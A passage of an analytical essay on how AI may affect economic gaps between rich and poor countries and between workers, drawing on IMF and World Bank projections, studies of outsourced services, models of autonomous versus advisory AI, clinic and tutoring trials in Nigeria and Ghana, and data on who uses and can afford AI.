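Cerutti and colleagues conclude that the growth effect in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income ones. That holds for the United States, but Europe's gain is only about 1.6 times that of low-income countries. Output in low-income countries rises half as much as in the United States, although their productivity boost is only about a quarter as large. In the model, the rest of their output gain comes from extra investment and from trade with countries that gain more.

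These effects are small next to ordinary differences in growth. If American output rises by 5.4% and a poor country's by 2.7%, the ratio between them grows by 2.6%. A poor country that grew two percentage points a year faster than the United States would make that up in about 16 months. With the small boost, the ratio grows by 0.9%, so in this model a more powerful AI leaves poor countries further behind. The large boost may be more realistic. The World Bank cites an estimate that AI had raised output per hour in American businesses by 2.2% by 2026, although that estimate relies on a comparison with a forecast made in January 2020, before the pandemic.

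Two more scenarios keep the large boost. In the first, export controls or shortages halve access in all emerging and low-income countries except China. Their gains shrink by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. In the second, every emerging and low-income region becomes as well prepared as the best country in its group, with emerging Asia reaching Malaysia's level, for example. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Preparedness in low-income countries rises by about a quarter. If their output gain rose by the same proportion, it would reach about 3.4%, still well below 5.4%. Even with American preparedness, their productivity boost would be 59% of the American one because they are less exposed to AI.

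One side effect helps poorer countries a little. In the model, AI greatly raises productivity in services that rich countries don't trade internationally, such as education and health care. These services become cheaper, and the dollar's inflation-adjusted value falls somewhat against other currencies. People in poorer countries can then buy more from abroad, but their exports become more expensive for foreigners.

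In 2026 work for the IMF, Barhoumi and colleagues also expect advanced economies to be better placed to gain in both their slow and fast scenarios, because these countries are better prepared and have better access. This is expert judgement about the same factors, so it adds little independent evidence. In *The Next Great Divergence*, UNDP compares AI with industrialisation and warns that it could end decades of narrowing gaps between countries, because countries start with such unequal infrastructure, skills and institutions.

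### Jobs at risk and jobs that AI could improve

The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, argues that developing countries have more to gain from AI than rich ones and less to fear. His main evidence is a count of jobs that the World Bank (2026) published with its *World Development Report*. The last column is calculated from the Bank's figures.

| | Jobs AI could automate | Jobs AI could make more productive | Jobs improved per job at risk |
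|---|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income countries | 4.5% | 16.2% | 3.6 |
| High-income countries | 14.2% | 18.7% | 1.3 |

These shares are based on ratings of 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations by Gmyrek and colleagues at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. The World Bank assumes that AI is more likely to automate occupations with high ratings and more likely to help workers in occupations with middling ratings. The 16.2% is therefore the share of jobs with middling ratings, and is not based on observed gains in those workers' productivity.

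Gill's foreword to the report gives different numbers, without citing a source. He writes that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing countries and more than a third in high-income ones. The first claim is compatible with 4.5%, but the second is far above 14.2%. "More than a third" may refer to all the jobs AI could affect in high-income countries, whether it replaces or helps the worker. The two shares in the table add up to 32.9%, slightly below a third.

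Researchers can also define exposure to AI more loosely. The Bank counts only about a quarter of occupations as exposed in its main estimates, whereas the IMF counts half. By the IMF's definition, 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed, 42% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. The ranking is the same under both definitions, but the shares depend heavily on how many occupations researchers count as exposed.

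Workers' ability to benefit from AI also depends on internet access. In a study of 135 countries, economists at the ILO and the World Bank found that workers whose jobs AI could automate often have internet access already, while many workers it could help do not. Clerks in banks and call centres, for example, work at connected computers. Teachers could use AI to plan lessons, but 68% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no consistent internet connection in 2024, and 32% had no regular electricity.

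Suppose that 90% of the workers at risk in developing countries are online, but only 40% of those who could gain are. These percentages are invented to illustrate how much access matters. The share of jobs at risk would fall only from 4.5% to about 4%, while the share that could improve would fall from 16.2% to about 6.5%. That would leave 1.6 jobs that could improve for each one at risk, down from 3.6, and the advantage over rich countries would nearly disappear.

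People in poorer countries do less office work. The World Bank takes this to mean that fewer of them will lose their jobs to AI, while the IMF's formula implies that their countries have less to gain from it. Having fewer jobs at risk doesn't help a country catch up unless its output also grows faster.

The stronger argument for catching up is that AI could be worth more where expertise is scarce. A large American farm may already pay for forecasts and an agronomist, so AI saves it some money, while a smallholder with neither can make decisions that were impossible before. In response to AI weather forecasts, some farmers in the Indian state of Telangana raised their spending on the farm by up to a third, and others saved as much as $560 each. The same reasoning applies to cheap tutoring and medical tools.

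The IMF's formula misses most of this because it estimates what AI could do from the jobs people hold now. Farming scores low because language models can't plough or harvest, but a good forecast can raise a farmer's income without AI doing any of the farmer's tasks. Nobody knows how much such tools could add to national income, because the evidence comes from individual projects rather than whole economies.

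### Call centres, software and back offices

Counting today's jobs also reveals little about where a developing country's next good jobs will come from. In Kenya, finance, professional services, and information and communication technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. AI can do much of the work in these industries. Exports of such services created many jobs in India and the Philippines. About 1.3 million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced business services.

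AI could increase or reduce this employment. Suppose 100 agents in Manila answer calls for a foreign bank. An AI assistant that suggests replies lets each of them handle 25% more calls, so 80 agents can do the same work and each call costs 20% less. If the bank responds to the lower cost by sending 25% more calls, all 100 keep their jobs. But if AI can answer the calls alone at a tenth of the cost, the bank has no reason to pay agents for any call that AI can handle.

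The clearest evidence of harm comes from South Asia. World Bank economists compared vacancies at about 196,000 firms before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Vacancies at firms fairly exposed to AI fell by 1.6% relative to less exposed firms. The slowdown was larger at local branches of multinational companies and smaller at firms without foreign customers, as one would expect if foreign companies were automating work they had sent abroad. Monthly vacancies fell by about 20% in the most exposed white-collar occupations where AI can easily replace workers.

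Firms can advertise fewer vacancies while keeping their staff. Technology companies in many countries also cut hiring after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, and those cuts would affect their Indian offices too. But a slowdown in South Asian economies would not easily explain the contrast between globally connected and local firms.

Freelance work has fallen more sharply. Betai and Chen found that the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries on one large online platform fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Clients can stop hiring freelancers at any time, whereas call-centre contracts can run for years, so similar declines may appear later elsewhere. Those declines may be smaller, because freelancers' small writing, translation and design tasks are among the easiest for AI.

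Other studies found no clear harm. Bastos and Nayyar examined American trade in services and found no measurable effect. Stapleton and O'Kane found that AI increased outsourcing to developing countries by making firms more productive, but their study dates from 2021, before companies could buy conversational AI. Huang and colleagues looked at online vacancies in 84 economies up to 2025 and found a clear loss in high-income countries but only a small and statistically uncertain one elsewhere. But online adverts cover poor countries badly, and an economy-wide average can hide losses in a small export industry.

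The evidence suggests that AI has begun to reduce hiring for exported office work but has not yet caused large job losses. Counting existing jobs understates the risk for countries that hope to follow India, because a country without call centres may never get them. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have built up service exports, in a region where youth unemployment in some countries exceeds 25% to 30% and is highest among the educated.

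Manufacturing may not offer an easy alternative, because countries have traditionally attracted factories with cheap labour, and that advantage shrinks if robots become able to do complex assembly. AI could open new markets, though. Machine translation raised international sales on eBay by 17.5%, and better translation could let an accountant in Dakar work for clients who speak only German. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could raise global trade by 34% to 37% by 2040, partly by making customs and communication cheaper. But a larger market helps workers in poorer countries only if customers still want a person to do the work.

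### Who earns from chips, data centres and models

Countries can also earn money from AI by supplying the goods used to build it. Chips, electronics and other goods used in AI systems grew from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. In the body of its report, the World Bank estimates that low- and middle-income countries supply between a third and 39% of these exports, depending on which products count, but in the overview it gives a figure of about half. The earnings go to a few of these countries, and the largest exporters are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, in that order.

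Export figures overstate what these countries earn. If a Thai factory imports $80 of chips and parts and assembles them into a circuit board that it exports for $100, the board counts as $100 of exports, but only $20 stays in Thailand. The most profitable work, such as chip design, needs a great deal of capital, research and specialised skill. Several developing countries mine minerals needed for chips, but most of the value is added after mining.

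Some countries have moved up this chain. Malaysia spent decades building expertise in assembling and manufacturing chips, and in 2025 a local company, SkyeChip, launched the first 7-nanometre chip designed in the country. Malaysia had an electronics industry to build on, which most low-income countries lack.

Data centres accounted for more than a fifth of worldwide foreign investment in new facilities in 2025. Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten largest recipients. Microsoft plans to invest $17.5 billion in Indian data centres by 2029. These projects bring in foreign currency and construction work, but they use a lot of power and water, and it is unclear how many permanent jobs they create. Some governments, such as Uzbekistan's, give up part of the revenue to attract them by offering tax exemptions and cheaper electricity.

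A country's income from AI also depends on who owns the companies operating there. If an American company's data centre in Malaysia makes a $100 million profit, that profit counts towards Malaysia's output but America's national income. The IMF's model has no foreign ownership, so all profits stay in the country where companies earn them. The model may therefore understate how much AI widens gaps in national income, even if its estimates of output are right.

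Most developers of leading models are American or Chinese. In 2025, private investment in AI was $285 billion in the United States, more than 20 times as much as in China, which ranked second. The World Bank classified about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that 72% adapt existing technology for other businesses, 12% adapt it for consumers, and fewer than 1% build the underlying models. Adapting models is much cheaper than training them, and a start-up that sells farm software in Nigeria keeps its profits in the country if its owners live there. But the start-up depends on the terms set by the model's developer.

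### What decides between the two cases

The World Bank's own projections are closer to the IMF's than Gill's optimism suggests. In its chapter on economic effects, the Bank finds a high probability that AI will increase inequality between countries, and estimates that productivity gains will be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises the yearly growth that advanced economies can sustain in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6%, and that of developing economies from 4.1% to 4.9%.

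Even then, developing economies grow faster, so AI slows their catching up without reversing it. With growth rates of 1.2% and 4.1%, the ratio between the two groups' total output halves in about 25 years. With 3.6% and 4.9%, it takes about 56 years. Incomes per person converge more slowly in both cases, because populations grow faster in poorer countries. The average for developing economies also includes large, fast-growing countries such as China and India, so a low-income country that was barely catching up could start to fall behind.

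Whether poorer countries catch up depends most on how soon their firms use AI for serious work. The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains between richer and poorer countries to lower adoption and one-third to lower exposure. In the IMF's figures, about 60% of the gap between the United States and low-income countries comes from preparedness and 40% from exposure. Adoption can change faster than exposure, which depends on the jobs people do and changes over decades.

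In the World Bank's main projection, use of AI in developing countries grows more than tenfold by 2035, yet the gap in use with rich countries widens from 24 percentage points to 46. For poorer countries to catch up in adoption by 2055, their use would have to grow nearly twentyfold by 2035. The Bank considers growth that fast unlikely, but small interventions can have large effects. In one study, start-ups in middle- and high-income countries joined a programme where they learned how other firms had used AI successfully. Adoption rose by 44%, and revenue almost doubled. Start-ups that join such programmes are unusually ambitious, so an ordinary shop or workshop would probably gain less.

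Adoption also has to raise productivity. Managers in the six developing countries that the World Bank surveyed expect AI to raise their output by 11% in three years with the same number of workers, compared with 7% in the United States. That difference would help poorer countries catch up, but the managers are guessing about a technology they have only begun to use, and their estimates range from 2% to 21% depending on how fast AI develops. In China, Luo and colleagues found that innovation in AI raised productivity only in provinces with well-developed markets, finance and digital infrastructure. If the same is true between countries, AI will help richer countries most.

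However, both institutions' growth estimates may understate AI's value as a substitute for scarce experts, because they start from tasks that people already do and leave out advice that nobody could previously afford. To narrow gaps between countries, AI tools would have to raise incomes for millions of farmers and small traders, and those gains would have to exceed what rich countries get from automating office work. The results from Telangana make the first condition plausible, but there is no evidence yet for the second.

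The last uncertainty is whether AI will become able to do manual work. The World Bank projects that about 25% of jobs in developing countries will be exposed to AI by 2035 if it improves moderately, and more than 50% if robots make rapid progress, because AI could then do much of the work in factories and fields. In the IMF's formula, higher exposure means larger gains, so poorer countries would benefit. But robots that can do this work would also remove much of the reason to build factories where wages are low, and the IMF's model doesn't include workers who lose their jobs to machines.

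## Does the way AI is designed change who gains?

A company can use the same language model to suggest replies to its support staff, as in the customer-support study, or to answer customers without them. Developers and employers make this choice, and they also choose whose work to build tools for and how far to adapt those tools to the places where people will use them. In economic models, such choices can determine which workers gain, though there is little direct evidence on pay.

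### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) gives the clearest account of why autonomy matters. In its model, a person's knowledge is a number from 0 to 1, the share of problems that person can solve alone. Each project involves one problem and produces one unit of output if someone solves it. People who know less start the projects and pass the problems they can't solve to people who know more. In the paper's illustrations, helping with one problem takes half as long as a project, so an expert can support two workers who know nothing, or four who can solve half of their problems alone.

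Without AI, people with a knowledge level above about 0.76 become full-time advisers. The least knowledgeable worker gets help from the least knowledgeable adviser, so 76% of that worker's projects succeed. The adviser's time costs 0.41 per project, which leaves the worker about 0.36.

Now suppose firms can rent any number of AI agents, each with a knowledge of 0.425. An agent working alone earns 0.425 per project on average, so that is its price. An expert who can solve every problem can oversee about 3.5 agents, each of which earns 1 and costs 0.425, so the expert makes 2.00, up from 1.58 with human workers. The best advisers therefore switch to overseeing agents, and the least knowledgeable workers have to turn to people with a knowledge of only 0.53. These advisers charge less, but more projects fail, and the workers' pay falls to 0.27.

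Agents with a knowledge of 0.85 are good enough to advise people. With an agent's help, a worker who knows nothing succeeds 85% of the time and keeps 0.43 after paying half of the proceeds for that help, more than the worker earned before AI. People who know about as much as the agents lose. Someone with a knowledge of 0.85 earned 1.00 as an adviser before AI and now earns 0.85, the same as an agent.

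If the AI can only advise and can't complete projects itself, spare computing power has no other use and costs nothing to rent. The worker who knows nothing therefore keeps the whole 0.85. The best experts earn less than they did without AI, because most workers no longer need them. The table shows pay calculated from the model's equations with these settings.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person | Average pay |
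|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| Basic AI (0.425), works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Basic AI, only advises | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| Advanced AI (0.85), works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Advanced AI, only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 |

Total output is always higher when AI can work alone, because computing power not needed for advice can complete projects. Ide and Talamàs therefore see a trade-off between output and equality in any rule that limits AI's autonomy. But the income from those extra projects goes to the owners of the computing power, and the table doesn't include that income. With the advanced AI, people earn more from work on average if the AI only advises, even though the economy produces less.

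Even the most knowledgeable person would lose if the AI knew as much as they did. The result that people at the top gain also assumes that computing power is plentiful and that advisers can support large enough teams. In an earlier version of the paper, the most knowledgeable people could lose from AI if helping took up much more of their time.

The same AI agent can also have opposite effects in two countries. Suppose its knowledge level is 0.7. In a country where the least knowledgeable adviser is at 0.76, the agent does routine work, and the least knowledgeable people may lose. In a country where the least knowledgeable adviser is at 0.6, it replaces some advisers and gives the least knowledgeable people better help than they had. This is consistent with the hope that AI will be worth more where expertise is scarce, though it would also push some of a poorer country's professionals back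 into routine work.

Ide and Talamàs think their model explains why studies of AI and inequality disagree. In the experiments where weaker workers gained most, the AI tools gave advice. Berger and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, job adverts fell for office jobs requiring little knowledge and rose for executives, as the model predicts for a basic AI that works alone. But ChatGPT was mostly an adviser at the time, and hiring fell for several other reasons, so the adverts are weak evidence for the model. Whether AI advises or works alone still matters for forecasts. Althoff and Reichardt compare simplification, the main reason wage gaps narrow in their model, to AI that only advises.

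### When assistance still widens gaps

Keeping people in charge of every task doesn't guarantee smaller pay gaps. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, built two models in which AI takes over no tasks. In one, workers need special expertise to use AI, and better AI makes that expertise useful for more tasks. Productivity and wage inequality both rise, but inequality rises less if more people have the expertise. A tool that anyone can use after a few hours of training might therefore spread the gains more widely than an equally powerful one that takes a year to master.

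In the other model, AI changes which tasks people can do with the skills they already have. Productivity depends most on tasks that too few people can do, while wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. Suppose a hospital has plenty of receptionists but hardly anyone who can take scans. A tool that lets receptionists take scans relieves both the shortage and the crowding, but one that lets porters work as receptionists adds little output and makes the crowding worse. As AI improves, productivity and inequality can therefore rise together for a while and then move in opposite directions, or the reverse.

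### Building tools for nurses, technicians and tradespeople

Some economists want developers to aim for tools that let people without advanced degrees do more expert work. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson makes a political as well as an economic case for AI that extends what workers can do. He argues that if AI imitates people closely enough to replace them, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever owns the machines. When AI helps workers do things they couldn't do before, employers still need them, so they can insist on a share of the gain.

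Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Of the five kinds of technical change they describe, only the creation of new tasks always meets this test. Levelling can fail it by making a skill so common that it loses its value. *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) includes among its examples of harm machines that make expertise irrelevant, as the navigation app Waze did to London taxi drivers' knowledge.

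Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with aircraft mechanics, who need federal certification in the United States and typically earn $79,000 a year. They imagine one tool that uses cameras and sensors to guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, and another that only a trained mechanic can use. The mechanic sends the second tool photographs, readings and notes, and it suggests tests, fills in the paperwork and creates practice cases for training. Both tools speed up maintenance, but the first makes a mechanic's training unnecessary, while the second makes it more useful.

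A pro-worker tool doesn't necessarily reduce inequality, however. Suppose the guiding tool lets a cleaner on $35,000 become a technician on $50,000. The cleaner gains, the certified mechanic loses, and the gap between them shrinks. The assistant protects the mechanic's pay but doesn't help the cleaner. It would narrow the gap between mechanics and better-paid graduates, but widen the gap between mechanics and everyone below them unless it also made it easier to qualify as a mechanic.

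### Why firms may prefer to replace workers

Employers often gain more from tools that cut pay. Suppose the assistant makes each mechanic's work worth $20,000 more a year, and half of that goes to the mechanics in higher pay because their skills are worth more. The airline would then pay up to $10,000 a year per mechanic for the tool. The guiding tool might not improve the work, but if it lets the airline hire people at $50,000 instead of $79,000, it is worth up to $29,000 a year per mechanic. A developer would therefore earn more by building the guiding tool, even though it adds less to output. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about incentives, and add that AI researchers tend to see their highest goal as building machines that surpass people at everything.

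General-purpose models also make a developer's intentions less important. A specialised assistant for aircraft mechanics and a system that replaces them could run on the same model, with different instructions and a different interface. The developer sells access to the model for either use, and the airline decides which to adopt.

An AI tool that helps workers may also help to replace them. The support company's tool learned from its workers' chats, and every suggestion that a worker accepts or corrects could help train a system that needs no worker. In Ide and Talamàs's model, if the advanced AI starts working alone rather than only advising, pay for the least knowledgeable person falls by about half, from 0.85 to 0.43. That is still more than they would earn without AI, but most of the gain from its advice is lost.

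Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AI is better suited to working with people, because a tool that works alone has to be almost flawless, while one that assists a person, such as a doctor's stethoscope, can be useful without being infallible. This argument weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes, and it assumes that workers can recognise bad advice.

### A second opinion in Nigerian clinics

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, are often the main provider in rural clinics without a doctor. Twenty-one of them examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined each patient independently and, for 491 of them, compared the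 plans from before and after the AI's comments without knowing which was which.

The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians saw little or no improvement. The researchers also offered patients laboratory tests for three common conditions, to check whether the AI had led health workers to test the right people.

| | Tested by health worker alone | Tested with AI advice | Tested by physician | Had symptoms and an abnormal result |
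|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% | 2.6% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 10.9% |

The AI reduced unnecessary malaria tests, but it added tests for anaemia and urinary infections without finding noticeably more cases. One of the 27 extra anaemia tests was positive, as was one of the 15 extra tests for urinary infections. A urine test costs only about 50 cents, so the extra ones might still be worth paying for. The physicians were no better at finding anaemia, and missed most cases.

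The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and a third would have taken it further away. Health workers followed 34% of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed were improvements by this standard, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. This resembles the judgement burden in the earlier experiments and casts doubt on the idea that a fallible assistant can turn a less trained worker into an expert.

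Abaluck and colleagues didn't establish that the training data caused the model to recommend fewer malaria tests and more blood and urine tests. A model trained mostly on data from rich countries might well do this, but the physicians on site also ordered far fewer malaria tests, partly because it was the dry season. The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* Much more capable models have appeared since.

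A larger study in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), seems more encouraging. Across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians with an AI tool made fewer errors than those without it, but patients reported no significant difference in how they fared. The Nigerian results may be consistent with this, since academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the plans written with AI, while the physicians who had met the patients did not. Together, the studies suggest that AI may improve what clinicians write down more than it improves care.

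### Fitting AI to the place where people use it

Other cases show the mismatch between a tool and its surroundings more clearly. The World Bank describes a system for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients that researchers trained on British hospital records. It was much less accurate on patients in Viet Nam, whose ages and illnesses differed. In Thailand, a Google tool that looks for eye damage from diabetes rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from the conditions it was trained on. Nurses then relied on written medical histories and sent home patients who seemed unlikely to have the disease. Models can also do worse on regional varieties of a language. When researchers replaced one key word of formal Arabic with its Egyptian equivalent, a leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%.

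The school network Rising Academies designed Rori, an AI mathematics tutor used in Ghana, around local constraints. Pupils use it through WhatsApp on cheap phones with slow connections. It has more than 500 short lessons, each with a brief explanation and practice questions. A pupil who gets stuck receives a hint and then a worked solution. Language models let pupils reply in their own words instead of pressing buttons.

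*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) compared pupils at five schools who used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study periods with pupils at six schools who did not. Both groups took the same 35-question test twice, about seven months apart. Pupils with Rori improved by 5.13 questions and the others by 2.12, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, which Henkel and colleagues equate to about an extra year of learning. They estimate that Rori can cost as little as $5 per pupil a year to run. Each pupil needs a phone for only an hour a week, so a class can share a few.

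The true gain could be smaller. The researchers assigned whole schools to each group but analysed the results as if they had assigned pupils individually. With only eleven schools, one unusually good head teacher could account for part of the difference. About 30% of the pupils with Rori missed the final test, compared with 20% of the others, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. Rori also gave pupils an extra hour of mathematics a week, so part of the gain may come from practice that a worksheet could have provided. Calling the gain "a year of learning" makes it sound large, but pupils there normally learn little in a year, and here it means three more correct answers out of 35. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a larger trial in different types of school.

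The World Bank cites Rori in its case for what it calls small AI. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train and runs in a data centre that users reach over the internet, but some 2.2 billion people are still offline. Much smaller models can do many useful jobs, such as recognising a crop disease. A model built for one job can run on a phone without a connection, and developers can test it more thoroughly than one that answers any question.

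However, the Bank also counts a tool as small if people can reach it by text or voice call from a basic phone, even when a large model in a distant data centre produces the answers. Rori needs a connection, so its results are weak evidence about models that work offline. Studies of the crop-disease app Nuru are better evidence for those, but they measure correct diagnoses, not harvests or farmers' incomes. PROMPTS, a Kenyan chatbot for mothers that the Bank also counts as small, led more mothers to seek care in a randomised trial across 40 health facilities.

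### How far developers can steer the effects

The best evidence that design matters comes from education, because researchers can compare versions of one model. In Bastani and colleagues' school mathematics experiment, GPT-4 did much less harm when it was set up as a tutor than when pupils had unrestricted access. Google has since tested a tutoring mode of its general model, Gemini, in a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, described in the technical report *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). According to Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, pupils gained the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks, and in over 90% of conversations they worked on understanding instead of just asking for answers. Google was testing its own product, and its estimate in years of progress needs the same caution as Rori's.

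The Nigerian trial shows the limits of such control. The researchers spent months refining the model's instructions to keep it brief and avoid excessive testing, yet it still made many recommendations and added tests that found almost nothing. Designing AI to improve learning also doesn't necessarily raise pay. None of these trials measured earnings, and an employer can use a tool that teaches its workers well and still hire fewer of them.

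It is also hard to tell whether work is shifting from assistance to automation as agents spread. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed American workers and found that exposure scores, which estimate what AI could do in a job, explain only some of the variation in use across tasks. Chat logs record actual use, but Bick and colleagues warn that the logs measure something different from their survey. Chatbot logs may also miss agents that run inside a company's own software.

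Counting uses of AI can hide a large shift toward automation. Suppose workers ask AI for help 90 times, each time with half an hour of work, and hand over 10 tasks that would each have taken them five hours. Automation makes up 10% of uses but 53% of the hours (50 out of 95). If agents become able to do ten-hour tasks, and workers hand over 10 of those instead, automation rises to 69% of the hours but stays at 10% of uses.

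## How do prices and access decide who gains?

In most of the experiments where AI gave weaker workers the largest gains, researchers or employers provided the tool. Outside those experiments, people have to find it, pay for it or get it from an employer, and better-educated people use it more. In the Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school education or less.

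A gap in use that large could reverse the levelling. In the Argentine experiment, the score gap between the education groups nearly closed when everyone had the assistant. But if only 43% of the more educated group and 10% of the less educated group had used it, the first group's average score would have risen by 0.36 standard deviations and the second's by 0.12, widening the score gap from 0.55 to 0.78. To keep that gap from growing, 29% of the less educated group would have needed to use the assistant, about two-thirds of the other group's rate.

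This calculation is rough because it combines American rates of use with gains from one short task in Argentina, and the two studies define their education groups differently. Maria Lombardi, one of the economists who ran the Argentine experiment, also worries that AI is spreading fastest among people who are already highly skilled. In Arab News' *Will AI level up skills — or widen inequality?*, she attributes this to large technology firms, which now require staff to use AI and count that use in performance reviews.

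### Who uses AI in rich countries

AI use also rises with pay. The EDU Ledger's *AI use widespread for personal tasks* describes an American survey in which 9% of people earning less than $30,000 a year used AI for work, compared with 34% of those earning $100,000 or more. Among graduates, 55% said they were using AI more than they had a year earlier, compared with 24% of people who hadn't finished high school.

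The gap between men and women is smaller and depends on the product. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of both men and women said they used ChatGPT, but men were ahead on Google's Gemini (29% to 20%) and Microsoft's Copilot (22% to 13%). The gap seems larger at work than in personal life. In November 2025, 67% of men and 58% of women used AI in their personal lives, and 61% of men and 49% of women used it at work, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The gap at work was 14 points in April, but the two-point drop by November could easily be chance in surveys of about 1,100 people.

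The gap in AI use between larger and small firms is wider for advanced uses. In the World Bank's 2026 survey, larger American firms were about twice as likely as small ones to use chatbots but three times as likely to use agents or automated workflows.

### Price, job, employer or skill

Price can't explain much of the gap in who uses AI at all, because people can use ChatGPT and several rivals for free. The kind of work people do explains some of it. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for.

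A worker's occupation accounted for less than 20% of the variation in who used AI. In Bick and colleagues' analysis of individual tasks, the task itself accounted for 11% of the variation, and adding education, age, race and sex raised that only to 13%. Accounting for each person's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44%. People doing very similar work therefore differ a great deal in how much they use AI, and some use it for most of their work.

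The education gap can still be important. If two groups of equal size used AI at rates of 43% and 10%, that gap would account for only 14% of the variation between individuals, because most people in both groups don't use it. A person's general tendency to use AI also includes everything that stays the same across their tasks, such as their curiosity, their skill with software and their employer's rules. We therefore can't tell from the 44% whether workers or employers make the difference.

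Clerical work suggests that employers matter. Bick and colleagues predicted each occupation's use from its exposure and compared the prediction with what workers reported.

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
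| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |

Clerical workers may use AI less than predicted because they face standardised procedures and rules on confidential data, have little incentive to produce more, and may have weaker technical skills. The occupations that use AI more than predicted tend to give workers more freedom over how they work. Some of the figures are rough, since an occupation could have as few as 20 respondents, and the most surprising was 61%, for operators of construction equipment. But the overall pattern is a problem for the argument that AI helps weaker workers catch up. The best evidence of gains for weaker workers comes from customer support, yet fewer than a third of customer support workers use AI. Many clerical jobs are also highly exposed to automation and mostly done by women, who could lose work to AI before becoming more productive with it.

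AI use also varies by seniority within firms. A Boston Consulting Group survey cited in Alex Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?* found that managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), from the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics, reports that adoption at work is uneven and that a sizeable share of workers consider AI training important.

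Experience seems to make people use AI more widely. Bick and colleagues found that current users who had already used AI six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks, on an average of 4.7. Those early users may simply have been more enthusiastic, so the researchers also compared people in the same broad occupations whose other tasks were ones where AI use is common. Using AI for an extra tenth of those other tasks raised a worker's chance of using it on a given task by about 5 percentage points. If people mostly need help getting started, a few hours of paid training could do more for a receptionist than a cheaper subscription. Without such help, people whose jobs gave them an early start will keep extending their lead. Imas sees little sign that late adopters are catching up.

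### What AI costs in late 2026

Price matters more for how much AI people can use, and how capable it is, than for whether they can use it at all. Companies mainly offer a limited version for free, sell monthly subscriptions with higher limits and better models, and charge software firms and heavy users by the amount of text processed. OpenAI has the widest range of plans for individuals. The table uses its American prices from *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (January 2026) and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* (updated in the autumn). The last two columns compare these prices with a monthly income of $4,000 and with the average monthly income in low-income countries, about $62.

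| Plan | Monthly price | Main difference | Share of $4,000 | Share of $62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited use of a basic model | 0% | 0% |
| Go | $8 | More messages, files and images | 0.2% | 13% |
| Plus | $20 | Advanced reasoning, larger limits | 0.5% | 32% |
| Pro 100 | $100 | The most powerful models | 2.5% | 161% |
| Pro 200 | $200 | Higher limits | 5% | 322% |
| Pro 500 | $500 | Highest limits and the fastest model | 12.5% | 804% |

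The $62 average monthly income comes from a calculation on the forum Hacker News, which Imas cites, that a Pro subscription costs 38.6 months of income in low-income countries. That figure only makes sense for a year's subscription at $200 a month, since a single month's would imply an average income of about $5 a month. Most people in these countries earn less than the average, so a subscription would cost them even more months of income. Even in a rich country, someone on a low wage is unlikely to pay $200 a month themselves, though an employer may pay it for a programmer.

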